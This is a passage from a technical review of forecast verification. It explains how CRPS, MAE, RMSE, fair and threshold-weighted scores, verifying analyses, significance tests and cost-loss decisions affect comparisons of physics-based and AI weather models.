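Among the post-processed forecasts alone, the scores agree on 58 of 60 pairs because these models had similar calibration. Their CRPS was always between 0.71 and 0.74 times their MAE, close to the 0.707 of a perfect normal forecast. With ratios this similar, the CRPS and MAE can rank two models differently only if their MAEs are within about 4% of each other. The raw ensemble's ratio was 0.80 to 0.81, so the two scores could rank it differently from a post-processed model even when their MAEs were further apart.

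This agreement means that the models with the best CRPS did not have worse point forecasts, so a user who needs only one number can usually choose the same model as a user who needs probabilities. But the agreement may not hold among models trained in more varied ways, since most of Lakatos's models were fitted by minimising the CRPS.

The larger disagreements between the scores all involve spread. The raw ensemble had reasonable point forecasts but far too little spread around them, so its CRPS was worse. In the experiments by Brenowitz and colleagues, training smoothed the individual forecasts, which improved their RMSE but made the ensemble too uniform. Post-processing can often correct a raw ensemble by widening its distribution. It can also do this for a smoothed model's temperature forecast at one station, but a wider distribution doesn't restore the detail missing from a weather map.

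## Comparing models on equal terms

The way evaluators calculate a score can create or hide a difference between two models. Both RMSE and the CRPS depend on the number of ensemble members, the record used as the true temperature, and the days and stations chosen.

### The cost of a small ensemble

A small ensemble scores worse than a large one even if all its members come from the right distribution. The ensemble formula in section 3 shows by how much. Its second term averages the distance between members over M² pairs, but M of those pairs match a member with itself and add nothing. If two different members are a distance Δ apart on average, the average over all M² pairs is only (1 − 1/M)Δ, so

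expected CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½(1 − 1/M)Δ

This is Δ/(2M) more than the score of the complete distribution. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) derived the result in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*. They showed that it holds whenever the members are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them doesn't change their joint distribution, even if they aren't independent.

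In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the observation behaves like one more member, so E|X − Y| also equals Δ. The expected CRPS is then

Δ − ½(1 − 1/M)Δ = ½Δ(1 + 1/M)

compared with ½Δ for the complete distribution.

The RMSE of the ensemble mean also depends on ensemble size. If the members and the observation are independent and have the same mean and standard deviation σ, the average of M members has variance σ²/M around that mean, and the observation has variance σ². The expected squared error is therefore σ²(1 + 1/M), so the RMSE is √(1 + 1/M) times that of an infinitely large ensemble.

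| Members | Increase in CRPS | Increase in RMSE | Spread with the best ordinary CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 22% | 0.38σ |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 0.69σ |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.83σ |
| 20 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.91σ |
| 50 | 2% | 1% | 0.96σ |

If σ is 2 °C, a ten-member ensemble drawn from the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.241 °C. Model B's complete forecast in section 4 had the same score, although B's errors were 10% larger.

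The last column, calculated for normal distributions, also shows that a small ensemble can improve its ordinary CRPS by being overconfident, because the extra term Δ/(2M) is proportional to the spread. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) gives an example using the Brier score, with a one-member ensemble and an event that has a 25% chance. A member that predicts the event at random 25% of the time scores 0.375 on average, while one that never predicts it scores a better 0.25.

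The logarithmic score has the opposite bias. According to *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), it favours ensembles that are too wide when it is applied to a normal distribution fitted to a small ensemble.

### The fair CRPS

The fair CRPS leaves the self-pairs out of the average:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the observation. In section 3, four members forecast 18, 20, 21 and 25 °C, and the thermometer read 22 °C. The average distance to the observation was 2.5 °C and the double sum was 44 °C, so

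fair CRPS = 2.5 − 44/24 = 0.667 °C

compared with 1.125 °C for the ordinary score.

The integral form makes the correction easier to understand. At each threshold, the ordinary score squares the share of members on the wrong side. The fair score uses the chance that two different members, picked at random, are both on the wrong side:

| Interval | Members on the wrong side | Chance that both are wrong | Chance × width |
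|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 °C | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 21 °C | 2 of 4 | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| 21 to 22 °C | 3 of 4 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 22 to 25 °C | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The total is again 0.667 °C. A single member on the wrong side does not raise this score, which is why Lang and colleagues mixed in some of the ordinary score for training (section 3).

Evaluators can also estimate how an ensemble would score at another size. For example, increasing it from 10 to 50 members should lower the ordinary CRPS by ½(1/10 − 1/50)Δ, or 0.04Δ.

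The correction assumes that the members behave like independent draws from one distribution. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* points out that some post-processing breaks this assumption. The assumption also failed in *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024), which generated 200 members from a smaller set of regression outputs. The study reduced them to ten quantiles for comparison with ECMWF's ten members.

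This made the ensembles the same size, but it probably gave the larger one an advantage. Ferro cites Jochen Bröcker's result that the ten values with the best expected CRPS are the quantiles at the 5%, 15%, …, 95% levels. For a normal distribution, these quantiles score 0.7% worse than the complete distribution, while ten random draws score 10% worse.

There are also reasons to leave the score uncorrected. The software package scoringrules scores the ensemble as issued by default because, according to its documentation, people usually have to make decisions with only the members they have. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a diffusion model for weather, uses the ordinary score because its forecasts start from a limited set of analyses, and reusing these for extra members would violate the assumption behind the correction. The ordinary CRPS is therefore appropriate for judging a product that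 will always have ten members, while the fair CRPS is better for judging a model that could later run with more.

Evaluators should treat RMSE the same way. A fair version divides the members' variance (calculated with M − 1) by M and subtracts the result from each squared error before averaging. The square root has to come after the averaging because the corrected value can be negative on a single day. For example, the four members above have a mean of 21 °C and a variance of 8.67, so the squared error of 1 becomes 1 − 8.67/4 = −1.17. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses fair versions of both scores.

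Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, instead report the fair CRPS beside an uncorrected RMSE for ATLAS, NVIDIA's family of AI weather models. They acknowledge the bias, which is harmless here. With 56 members it raises RMSE by 0.9%, compared with 1.0% for a 50-member ensemble. (The formula printed for their CRPS lacks the factor ½ in the second term. This is presumably a misprint, since a calibrated ensemble would otherwise score zero on average.)

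Mixing the ordinary and fair CRPS matters more for small ensembles, and it shifts the benchmark ratios in section 5. For a calibrated ten-member ensemble with normal errors, CRPS/MAE is about 0.73 with the ordinary CRPS and 0.66 with the fair CRPS, instead of 0.71.

### Single numbers against distributions

No such correction exists for a model that issues one number, because the fair formula would divide by zero and Ferro shows that only trivial scores are fair for a one-member ensemble. Evaluators usually drop the second term, as *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) does, so the model's CRPS equals its MAE.

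This rule penalizes point models. With normal errors, the CRPS of a perfect median is 41% higher than that of the true distribution (section 4). A single run of a physics-based model does even worse, because it is at best one random draw from the true distribution. The factor 1 + 1/M is then 2, so its expected CRPS is at least twice that of the true distribution.

The argument for the rule is that a single number gives its user no information about uncertainty, and a score should reflect this. The rule also lets one formula cover every model. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for a benchmark of general-purpose time series models, which forecast temperatures, river flows and other series before the outcomes exist.

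The rankings of the 12 models differ greatly between scores. These are four of the average ranks over ten datasets:

| Model | Average rank by RMSE | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | **3.30** | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | **2.30** |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are accurate but poorly calibrated. This result could also come from how the models' outputs were handled. An appendix describes a different rule for point forecasts, in which the benchmark builds a distribution from past errors or repeated runs. The two rules would give very different scores. Both models were also among those that led the weekly CRPS rankings at different times in July 2026, which would be surprising if their distributions were always poor. Knowing the coverage of their intervals would help settle the question.

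The public scorecard of dynamical.org, which compares weather models with station observations, uses the same rule. Its page *How Metrics Are Computed* states that both RMSE and MAE are computed from the ensemble mean. This is reasonable for temperature, because the mean of a small sample from a normal distribution varies less from sample to sample than the median does. With ten members, the expected MAE is about 5% above the ideal if the forecast is the mean and 7% above it if the forecast is the median.

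The scorecard's code uses the ordinary CRPS, which worsens a 20-member ensemble's score by 5% and a 50-member ensemble's by 2% because of their limited size. Having no spread worsens a single-number model's score by much more. An ensemble could therefore have the best CRPS even if its mean were less accurate, so the MAE column is better for comparing the central forecasts.

The main objection to the rule is that adding a spread to a point forecast takes little work. In the Australian study in section 6, a spread based only on past errors brought a single AI forecast close to the performance of a physics-based ensemble at short lead times. The gap between a raw point forecast and an ensemble may therefore exist mostly because nobody has added a spread to the point forecast yet.

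### The potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues propose converting every model's single-number forecasts into distributions in the same way, with isotonic regression, the method used to recalibrate forecasts in section 5. Their potential CRPS is the score of the best distributions this method can produce in hindsight. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to single-number forecasts in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*.

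For each model, place and lead time, the evaluator pairs every forecast with the temperature that followed. The evaluator then assigns each forecast a distribution so that the mean CRPS is as low as possible, under the constraint from section 5 that a warmer forecast can't receive a cooler distribution. This minimum is the potential CRPS.

A four-day example shows how the constraint works:

| Forecast | Observed | Fitted distribution | CRPS |
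|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 11 °C | 11 °C for certain | 0 °C |
| 12 °C | 14 °C | 13 or 14 °C, equally likely | 0.25 °C |
| 15 °C | 13 °C | 13 or 14 °C, equally likely | 0.25 °C |
| 16 °C | 18 °C | 18 °C for certain | 0 °C |

Of the middle two days, the one with the higher forecast had the lower temperature. The constraint rules out giving each of these days its own outcome, so the method pools the two days. The potential CRPS is 0.125 °C, compared with an MAE of 1.75 °C for the original forecasts. A sample this small is far too easy to fit, and Gneiting and colleagues recommend using several hundred to a few thousand cases.

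The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts. A constant warm bias doesn't change it, and neither does multiplying every forecast's departure from the seasonal average by the same positive factor, as in the smoothing example of section 2. In that section's simulation, the four forecasts with identical information all get the same potential CRPS. Comparing models on this score therefore removes much of the advantage a model gains from training on the evaluator's chosen loss.

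Gneiting and colleagues applied the potential CRPS to WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020 on a 1.5-degree grid. They compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from the same analysis, and scored all three against that analysis. For temperature near the ground, the potential CRPS was about 0.2 °C at one day and less than 1 °C at ten days. GraphCast was best at every lead time, followed by HRES and then Pangu-Weather. For pressure and wind, Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES.

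The choice of RMSE therefore doesn't fully explain GraphCast's lead over HRES. RMSE also doesn't automatically favour AI models. On the first version of WeatherBench, from 2020, physics-based models had much lower RMSE than the neural networks of that time.

The potential CRPS of HRES was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, with correlations near 1 across the grid. It was slightly lower than the ensemble's at a lead time of one day, probably because the method is fitted and scored on the same data. At seven and ten days it was higher, because the ensemble's information about how uncertain each day's forecast is matters more at those lead times, and the fitted distributions don't contain it.

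This last point is an important limit because two days with the same forecast temperature receive the same distribution, even if one is calm and the other stormy. The constraint is also only approximately right for temperature, because normal distributions with different spreads violate it (section 5). Walz and colleagues note that the violations are minor if the spreads are similar.

A model with a 5 °C bias can have an excellent potential CRPS, but its raw forecasts would be useless until someone corrected them. A point model's potential CRPS also isn't comparable with a probabilistic model's ordinary CRPS, because the point model's distributions are fitted to the same observations used to score them. A fairer test would fit the distributions on earlier years and score both models on later ones.

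### Which temperature counts as true

Evaluators usually score global models against an analysis, a gridded estimate of the weather that combines observations with a short model forecast. ECMWF produces two widely used analyses. The IFS analysis is the starting point for its operational forecasts, while ERA5 is a reanalysis that covers past decades. On the WeatherBench 2 scorecard, Google Research compares operational models with the IFS analysis and all others with ERA5, so two models in the same table may be scored against different analyses.

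The choice of analysis to score against can change how models rank on temperature. Gneiting and colleagues compared HRES, which starts from the IFS analysis, with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ERA5, and scored all three against both analyses. The order was generally the same for pressure and wind. For near-surface temperature, GraphCast stayed ahead of Pangu-Weather, but HRES's rank depended on the analysis and the lead time. At many grid points, the difference between HRES and the AI models wasn't statistically significant.

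A forecast that starts from an analysis inherits that analysis's errors, so scoring it against the same analysis makes it look more accurate than it is. ERA5 also uses observations from several hours after the nominal start time, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

Scoring each model against the analysis it starts from avoids penalising it for differences between analyses. Gneiting and colleagues found that skill then differed little between the ERA5 and IFS versions of the same AI model. The largest gap was for Pangu-Weather's one-day temperature forecasts, which scored 0.865 with ERA5 and 0.843 with the IFS analysis. If the two climatologies perform about equally well, this small difference in skill corresponds to a potential CRPS 14% lower with ERA5.

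A smooth analysis can also improve a centre's scores when its forecasts are verified against that analysis. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECMWF's two-day forecasts of low-level tropical wind didn't rank first when each centre's forecasts were verified against its own analysis, but had the smallest overall error when compared with observations.

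Station readings avoid this circularity but have errors of their own. A thermometer measures one spot, while a model's value represents an area that may be many kilometres wide. As in section 5, an independent mismatch with standard deviation τ raises the measured RMSE to √(RMSE² + τ²). With τ = 1 °C, models with true RMSEs of 1.0 and 1.2 °C would have measured RMSEs of 1.41 and 1.56 °C. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 20% to about 10%.

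The CRPS can change the order as well. Suppose two models have the same means, with normal errors of 1 °C, and differ only in spread:

| | Spread of 1.0 °C | Spread of 1.4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS against the true temperature | **0.564 °C** | 0.583 °C |
| CRPS against readings with τ = 1 °C | 0.818 °C | **0.798 °C** |

The model with the correct spread scores worse because it doesn't allow for observation error, and more data wouldn't change that. As in section 5, the solution is to add the observation error to both forecasts before scoring them.

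### Averages over unequal cases

A fair comparison must use the same days and stations for every model. Suppose one model has the perfect forecasts from section 4, with a CRPS of 0.564 °C on calm days and 1.693 °C on the equally common unsettled days. A second model is 5% worse every day but has no forecasts for half of the unsettled days. Its mean CRPS is 0.987 °C, against 1.128 °C for the first, so it appears 12% better. Wen and colleagues prevent this by ranking two models only on tasks for which both have valid scores.

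Even with identical cases, the method of averaging can decide the winner. In this example, one station is on the coast and the other is in the mountains:

| | Model A | Model B | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS on the coast | **0.50 °C** | 0.60 °C | 1.50 °C |
| CRPS in the mountains | 2.00 °C | **1.85 °C** | 3.00 °C |
| Mean CRPS | 1.250 °C | **1.225 °C** | 2.250 °C |
| Skill score from mean CRPS | 0.444 | **0.456** | 0 |
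| Average of the two skill scores | **0.500** | 0.492 | 0 |

Averaging errors in degrees gives more weight to the mountains, just as it gave more weight to unsettled days in section 4. A developer who wants a model that works well everywhere can average the skill scores instead, so that the same proportional improvement counts equally in every location.

### Skill scores and their references

A skill score can be high because its reference is poor. Gneiting and colleagues warn against using a single climatology for places or seasons that differ. Suppose a station's temperatures have a mean of 0 °C in January and 20 °C in July, with a standard deviation of 4 °C in each month. Forecasting the correct climatology for each month gives a CRPS of 2.26 °C. Pooling the two months into one reference distribution gives 6.13 °C, so the monthly climatology appears to have a skill of 0.63 without using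 any information about current weather.

Against a climatology that varies with the season, GraphCast's potential skill for temperature near the ground ran out after seven to ten days.

Climate change and a small ensemble also weaken a reference. For WeatherBench 2, Google Research builds a probabilistic climatology from 30 members, one for each year from 1990 to 2019, without correcting for warming. Suppose such a reference is 1 °C too cold at a station where the standard deviation is 4 °C, and is scored with the ordinary CRPS. The bias raises its CRPS from 2.26 to 2.33 °C, and having only 30 members raises it further to 2.40 °C. A long-range forecast with a CRPS of 2.00 °C would then have a skill of 0.17 instead of 0.11.

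Ferro and colleagues note that a small ensemble with some real skill can score below zero when the reference is a complete distribution. They recommend giving the reference the same number of members as the forecast.

To track progress over the years, ECMWF needs a reference that also reflects how predictable each season was. Haiden and colleagues use forecasts made with the fixed ERA5 system and add a normal distribution based on those forecasts' errors over the previous 30 days. An unusually predictable winter should improve the scores of both the reference and ECMWF's ensemble, so changes in skill depend more on the model. They call this reference challenging because it is a continuous distribution, while ECMWF's ensemble has only 50 members.

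### Testing for chance differences

A small difference in mean score may be due to which days were in the test. Since both models forecast the same days, the evaluator should test the daily differences, dₜ, instead of comparing two averages. Days that are hard to forecast raise both models' scores, and taking the difference removes most of this shared variation. A paired test can therefore detect differences as small as the 0.66% between two of Lakatos's models.

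The Diebold-Mariano test, named after the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, divides the mean difference by its standard error while allowing for dependence between days:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart. The sum usually stops at a chosen lag. If the models are equally good and n is large, DM should be between about −2 and 2 in 95% of tests.

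Suppose that model A's CRPS is on average 0.03 °C lower than model B's over 365 days, and that the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.25 °C. If the days were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.013 °C. The average difference would then be 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant. But if the daily differences have a correlation of 0.5 on adjacent days, 0.25 two days apart and zero at longer gaps, the variance of their average is 2.5 times as large. The average difference is then only 1.45 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance.

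Stations aren't independent either, because one weather system affects many of them. A simple precaution is to average the differences over all stations for each day, then test the daily averages.

Block resampling accounts for dependence without estimating each covariance. If two models are equally good, swapping their scores for a stretch of days should not systematically change the mean score difference. Gneiting and colleagues had two forecasts per day, so for a lead time of k days they divided the score differences into blocks of 2k forecasts. They randomly kept or reversed the sign of all the differences in each block, recalculated the mean, and repeated this 1,000 times. The observed mean difference is significant if few of the recalculated means are as large.

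A year contains little evidence at long lead times, because its 732 forecasts form 366 blocks at a lead time of one day but only about 37 at ten days.

Kossaifi and colleagues reduced the dependence by using 28 start dates in 2020, at least six days apart. They compared the models with a paired t-test, which treats the differences as independent. The best-performing version of ATLAS beat GenCast on both RMSE and the CRPS for about the first week, after which the differences weren't significant. With 28 cases, this is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at longer lead times. Kossaifi and colleagues also tested each variable and lead time separately. At the 5% level, about one test in twenty would show a significant difference even if the models were equally good, so an isolated significant result is weak evidence of a difference, but a consistent run across variables and lead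 times is more convincing.

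## Choosing a model for a purpose

The score used to choose a model should reflect how much harm forecast errors do to the person using the forecasts. Someone who plans around a single temperature should compare models by MAE if the harm grows in proportion to the error. RMSE is the better guide if doubling the error quadruples the harm. Someone who acts on probabilities or prediction intervals should give most weight to the CRPS.

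| Use | Main score |
|---|---|
| One number, costs proportional to the error | MAE of the median |
| One number, costs proportional to the squared error | RMSE of the mean |
| One number, misses in one direction cost more | Quantile loss |
| Probabilities or intervals, for many users or unknown costs | CRPS |
| One threshold, known costs | Average cost of the resulting decisions |
| Many thresholds, all in the extremes | Threshold-weighted CRPS |

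If each degree colder than forecast costs a heating company three times as much as each degree warmer, the single forecast with the lowest expected cost is the 0.25 quantile of the predictive distribution.

### A frost-protection decision

After the spring frost of 2023, fruit set in Korea was 16.5% lower than the year before for apples and 31.8% lower for pears, according to *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026). Growers can protect blossom with sprinklers, wind machines or covers, but false alarms also cost money.

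Suppose that protecting an orchard costs €1,000 a night and always works, while a frost without protection destroys €10,000 worth of fruit. If the chance of frost is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × €10,000. The grower should therefore protect when p exceeds the cost divided by the loss, which is 10% here. A point forecast of 2 °C doesn't give the grower enough information to decide. If the forecast errors are normally distributed, the chance of frost is 16% with a standard deviation of 2 °C, but only 2.3% with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

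As a hypothetical example, two models forecast the temperature on 100 spring nights, and both predict the mean correctly. The mean is 10 °C on the 80 mild nights and 2 °C on the 20 cold nights, and the standard deviation is 2 °C on all of them. Model D predicts the right standard deviation on mild nights but only 1 °C on cold ones, while Model E predicts the right standard deviation on cold nights but 4 °C on mild ones.

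| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Mean CRPS | **1.147 °C** | 1.275 °C |
| Expected cost, €10,000 crop | €31,700 | **€20,000** |
| Expected cost, €200,000 crop | **€20,000** | €100,000 |

Model D has a 10% lower CRPS than model E, but using it would cost the first grower much more. It gives a 2.3% chance of frost on cold nights, so this grower never protects the crop. With model E, the grower protects it on all 20 cold nights. The owner of the €200,000 crop should protect it whenever the chance of frost exceeds 0.5%. With model D, this owner would run the sprinklers only on cold nights. Model E gives a 0.6% chance even on mild nights, so the owner would run them every night.

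Forecasters often convert such costs into relative economic value. Richardson (2022) defines this in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* as the saving from using the forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one, both measured against a decision based on climatology alone. For the €10,000 crop, the value is 0 for model D and 0.41 for model E. For the €200,000 crop, it is 0.83 for model D and 0 for model E.

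### Whose costs the CRPS represents

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all temperatures (section 3), and each Brier score is an average over users. Let α be a user's C/L. Compared with acting on a perfect forecast, protecting unnecessarily costs an extra α per euro at risk, and failing to protect before a frost costs an extra 1 − α. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) calls this extra cost economic regret.

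Suppose that every α from 0 to 1 is equally common and all users receive the same probability p. If frost comes, those with α above p have failed to protect, and the average regret is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − α) dα = (1 − p)²/2

If it stays away, those with α below p have protected for nothing, and the average is

∫₀ᵖ α dα = p²/2

In both cases this is half the Brier score. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces the link between value and the Brier score to Allan Murphy's 1969 work.

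The CRPS suits a hypothetical group of users in which every temperature threshold and every cost-loss ratio is equally common. A fruit grower, by contrast, cares about one threshold near 0 °C and probably has a low cost-loss ratio. *GenCast* makes the same objection to the Brier score for extreme events, because preparing for them is often worthwhile even when their probability is low.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI diffusion model, on European forecasts for 2021. They simulated growers with different frost thresholds and costs, who always took the action with the lowest expected cost. The two models had similar CRPS for temperature, but at 15 days ahead, using the AI model instead of the ensemble lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for frost-sensitive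 ones.

These are the largest differences among many simulated tasks, and Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they found no published ones. They also scored each model against a different analysis. The exact percentages may not apply to a real farm, but the models' ranking changed between very similar tasks, which is a good reason to calculate costs directly when they are known.

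The CRPS can also be good enough on its own. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) added a frost-protection cost to the training loss of a model for winter temperatures in Berlin. Average costs hardly changed, probably because frost is common there and training with the general score, a multivariate version of the CRPS, already included many temperatures near 0 °C.

Most users can't state their costs. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 81% of people who used probabilistic weather information relied on experience or rules of thumb instead of a cost-loss model. The CRPS is a sensible default for these people, or for a weather service with many kinds of users.

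A probabilistic forecast also helps a wider range of users than a single forecast. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), one-day ensemble forecasts of unusually cold temperatures had positive value for cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.89, compared with 0.05 to 0.71 for a single forecast. At day ten, the ensemble's highest value was 0.26 to 0.27 for unusually cold or warm temperatures, while the single forecast's was at most 0.05.

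### Recalibrate before rejecting

A poor CRPS may come from a fault that takes minutes to fix, such as a stated spread that is too narrow. In section 4, model A had a lower RMSE than model B (2.0 °C against 2.2 °C) but a worse CRPS (1.363 °C against 1.241 °C), because its stated spread was only 0.5 °C, while model B's spread matched its RMSE.

To correct A, the modeller needs validation data, meaning cases kept out of both the training and the final test. Errors on the training data are often too small to use for this. The modeller divides each validation error by the stated spread and calculates

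k = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ ((yᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ)² ]

For model A, k is about 4. Multiplying every stated spread by 4 gives 2.0 °C and lowers the CRPS to 1.128 °C, below B's. The modeller should also rescale B's spreads, although its k will be close to 1, and should remove any constant bias from both models before rescaling.

This correction needs little data when the gap between the models is large. With B's errors 10% larger than A's, fitting A's spread to ten independent validation errors would make it wrong enough for A to score worse than B only about once in 200 attempts. If B's errors were only 2% larger, this would happen about one time in five. Errors from ten consecutive days provide less information than ten independent errors (section 7).

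If a station has a short record, the modeller can add data from similar stations. In *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*, Lerch (2016) did this for wind speed in Europe and got better forecasts than standard fitting methods produced.

Recalibration can also fail if conditions change between validation and use. A correction fitted in summer may be wrong in winter, and an upgrade to the weather model can make a correction obsolete. Scoring against a different estimate of the true temperature can also remove the benefit. Wessel and colleagues fitted EMOS to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. The correction improved the CRPS by 14% at a three-day lead time when they scored the forecasts against the same analysis. When they used ERA5 instead, the corrected forecasts were no better than the raw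 ones.

Multiplying the spread by a single number can't help much if the spread doesn't reflect how hard each day is to forecast. In section 4's example of calm and unsettled days, normal forecasts with the best constant spread had a CRPS of 1.201 °C. A model with errors 5% larger every day, but with the right spread for each type of day, would have a CRPS of 1.185 °C and be the better choice. Separate corrections for each season or station sometimes solve this problem, if each group has enough data.

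### Why scoring only the extreme days goes wrong

Judging models by how well they predicted a heatwave rewards exaggeration, because the comparison includes only days that turned out hot. Suppose the chance of exceeding 35 °C is 10% every day. On days that exceed it, an honest forecaster who said 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, while an alarmist who always says 100% has a perfect score of 0. Averaged over all days, the honest forecaster scores 0.09 and the alarmist 0.90.

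In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the same problem with whole distributions. They drew a mean μ from a normal distribution with variance 1/3, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ, the unconditional forecaster always gives the long-run distribution, and the extremist adds 2.5 to the mean of the perfect forecast. The restricted scores below use only outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%.

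| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, highest 5% | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.64** | 1.35 | **0.46** | 0.96 | **0.018** |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | **1.16** | 2.05 | **0.79** | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best on both restricted scores, despite being wrong by 2.5 on average. Even perfect forecasts look too low after an extreme outcome, because extremes usually require some chance as well as favourable conditions. When the outcome in this simulation was 3, the perfect forecaster's predicted mean was only 1 on average.

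If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true density multiplied by the same weight. When only days above a threshold count, the best-scoring forecast treats an exceedance as certain. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that a forecaster who expects this kind of evaluation risks nothing by exaggerating the chance of an extreme event, since nobody checks the forecast when the event doesn't happen.

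The problem is smaller when the weather is highly predictable. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster also had the best restricted scores once μ explained most of the variation. One-day temperature forecasts should therefore be affected less than ten-day ones. Choosing days by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem altogether.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Evaluators can emphasise extremes without discarding ordinary days by putting the weight on the temperature thresholds:

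twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}]² dx

With w(x) = 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it, the score covers only the hot part of the temperature scale but still includes every day. For an ensemble, this is the same as raising every member and observation below t to t, then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

In section 3's example, the members were 18, 20, 21 and 25 °C and the reading was 22 °C. With a threshold of 24 °C, the members become 24, 24, 24 and 25 °C and the observation becomes 24 °C. The score is 0.0625 °C, a small penalty for the member that wrongly forecast a temperature above the threshold. Because it penalises false alarms, the score remains proper, and it ranks the extremist last in the table above.

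The weight should cover the thresholds that matter to the user. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, give the example of w(x) = 1 above 40 °C for users whose decisions all depend on temperatures above that threshold. They also describe a comparison in which meteorologists' temperature forecasts did not differ significantly from automated ones in squared error, but were better at predicting extremes according to a threshold-weighted squared error. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, describes R software for calculating several weighted scores.

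The weighted score is still a weak test of the far tail. Taillardat and colleagues prove that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The Brier score illustrates why, because a forecaster who gives an event its true chance of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who calls it impossible has 0.0100. The expected difference would reach two standard errors only after about 1,600 independent days.

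At a very high threshold, the twCRPS can even rank the worse model first. If no observation in the test exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gives the least probability to temperatures above it gets the lowest twCRPS. In simulations with 100 heavy-tailed observations, Lerch and colleagues found that as the threshold rose, tests more often ranked a normal distribution above a better forecast with a heavier tail. They concluded that weighting the score generally adds little statistical power.

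Rankings can also change with the threshold. In one simulation by Taillardat and colleagues, the climatological forecaster ranked above an exaggerating forecaster only at thresholds above the 96th percentile. Evaluators should choose the threshold before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that makes their preferred forecaster win.

It helps to check tail calibration separately. This check compares the number of observed extremes with the number implied by the forecast probabilities, and tests whether the forecasts give the right distribution of temperatures above the threshold. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found that three kinds of model for UK wind speeds, including flexible neural networks, all failed such checks. Penalising tail errors during training made the forecasts of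 extremes more reliable but worsened overall calibration.

### Record-breaking heat in 2022

An October 2026 study by Wessel and colleagues applies most of these methods to temperature forecasts for all land areas in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. It defines a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same grid cell, month and hour. Because these thresholds were fixed in advance and the main scores include days without records, exaggerating forecasts doesn't improve a model's scores.

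The first three rows give the improvement over ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble at three days:

| | Raw ensemble | Ensemble with EMOS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | – | 14% | 17% | **25%** |
| Brier score, 90th percentile | – | 11% | 16% | **23%** |
| Brier score, records | – | 14% | 21% | **24%** |
| Observed records divided by number forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | **0.97** |
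| Records above every member, all lead times | 39–45% | **9–16%** | 11–21% | 9–17% |

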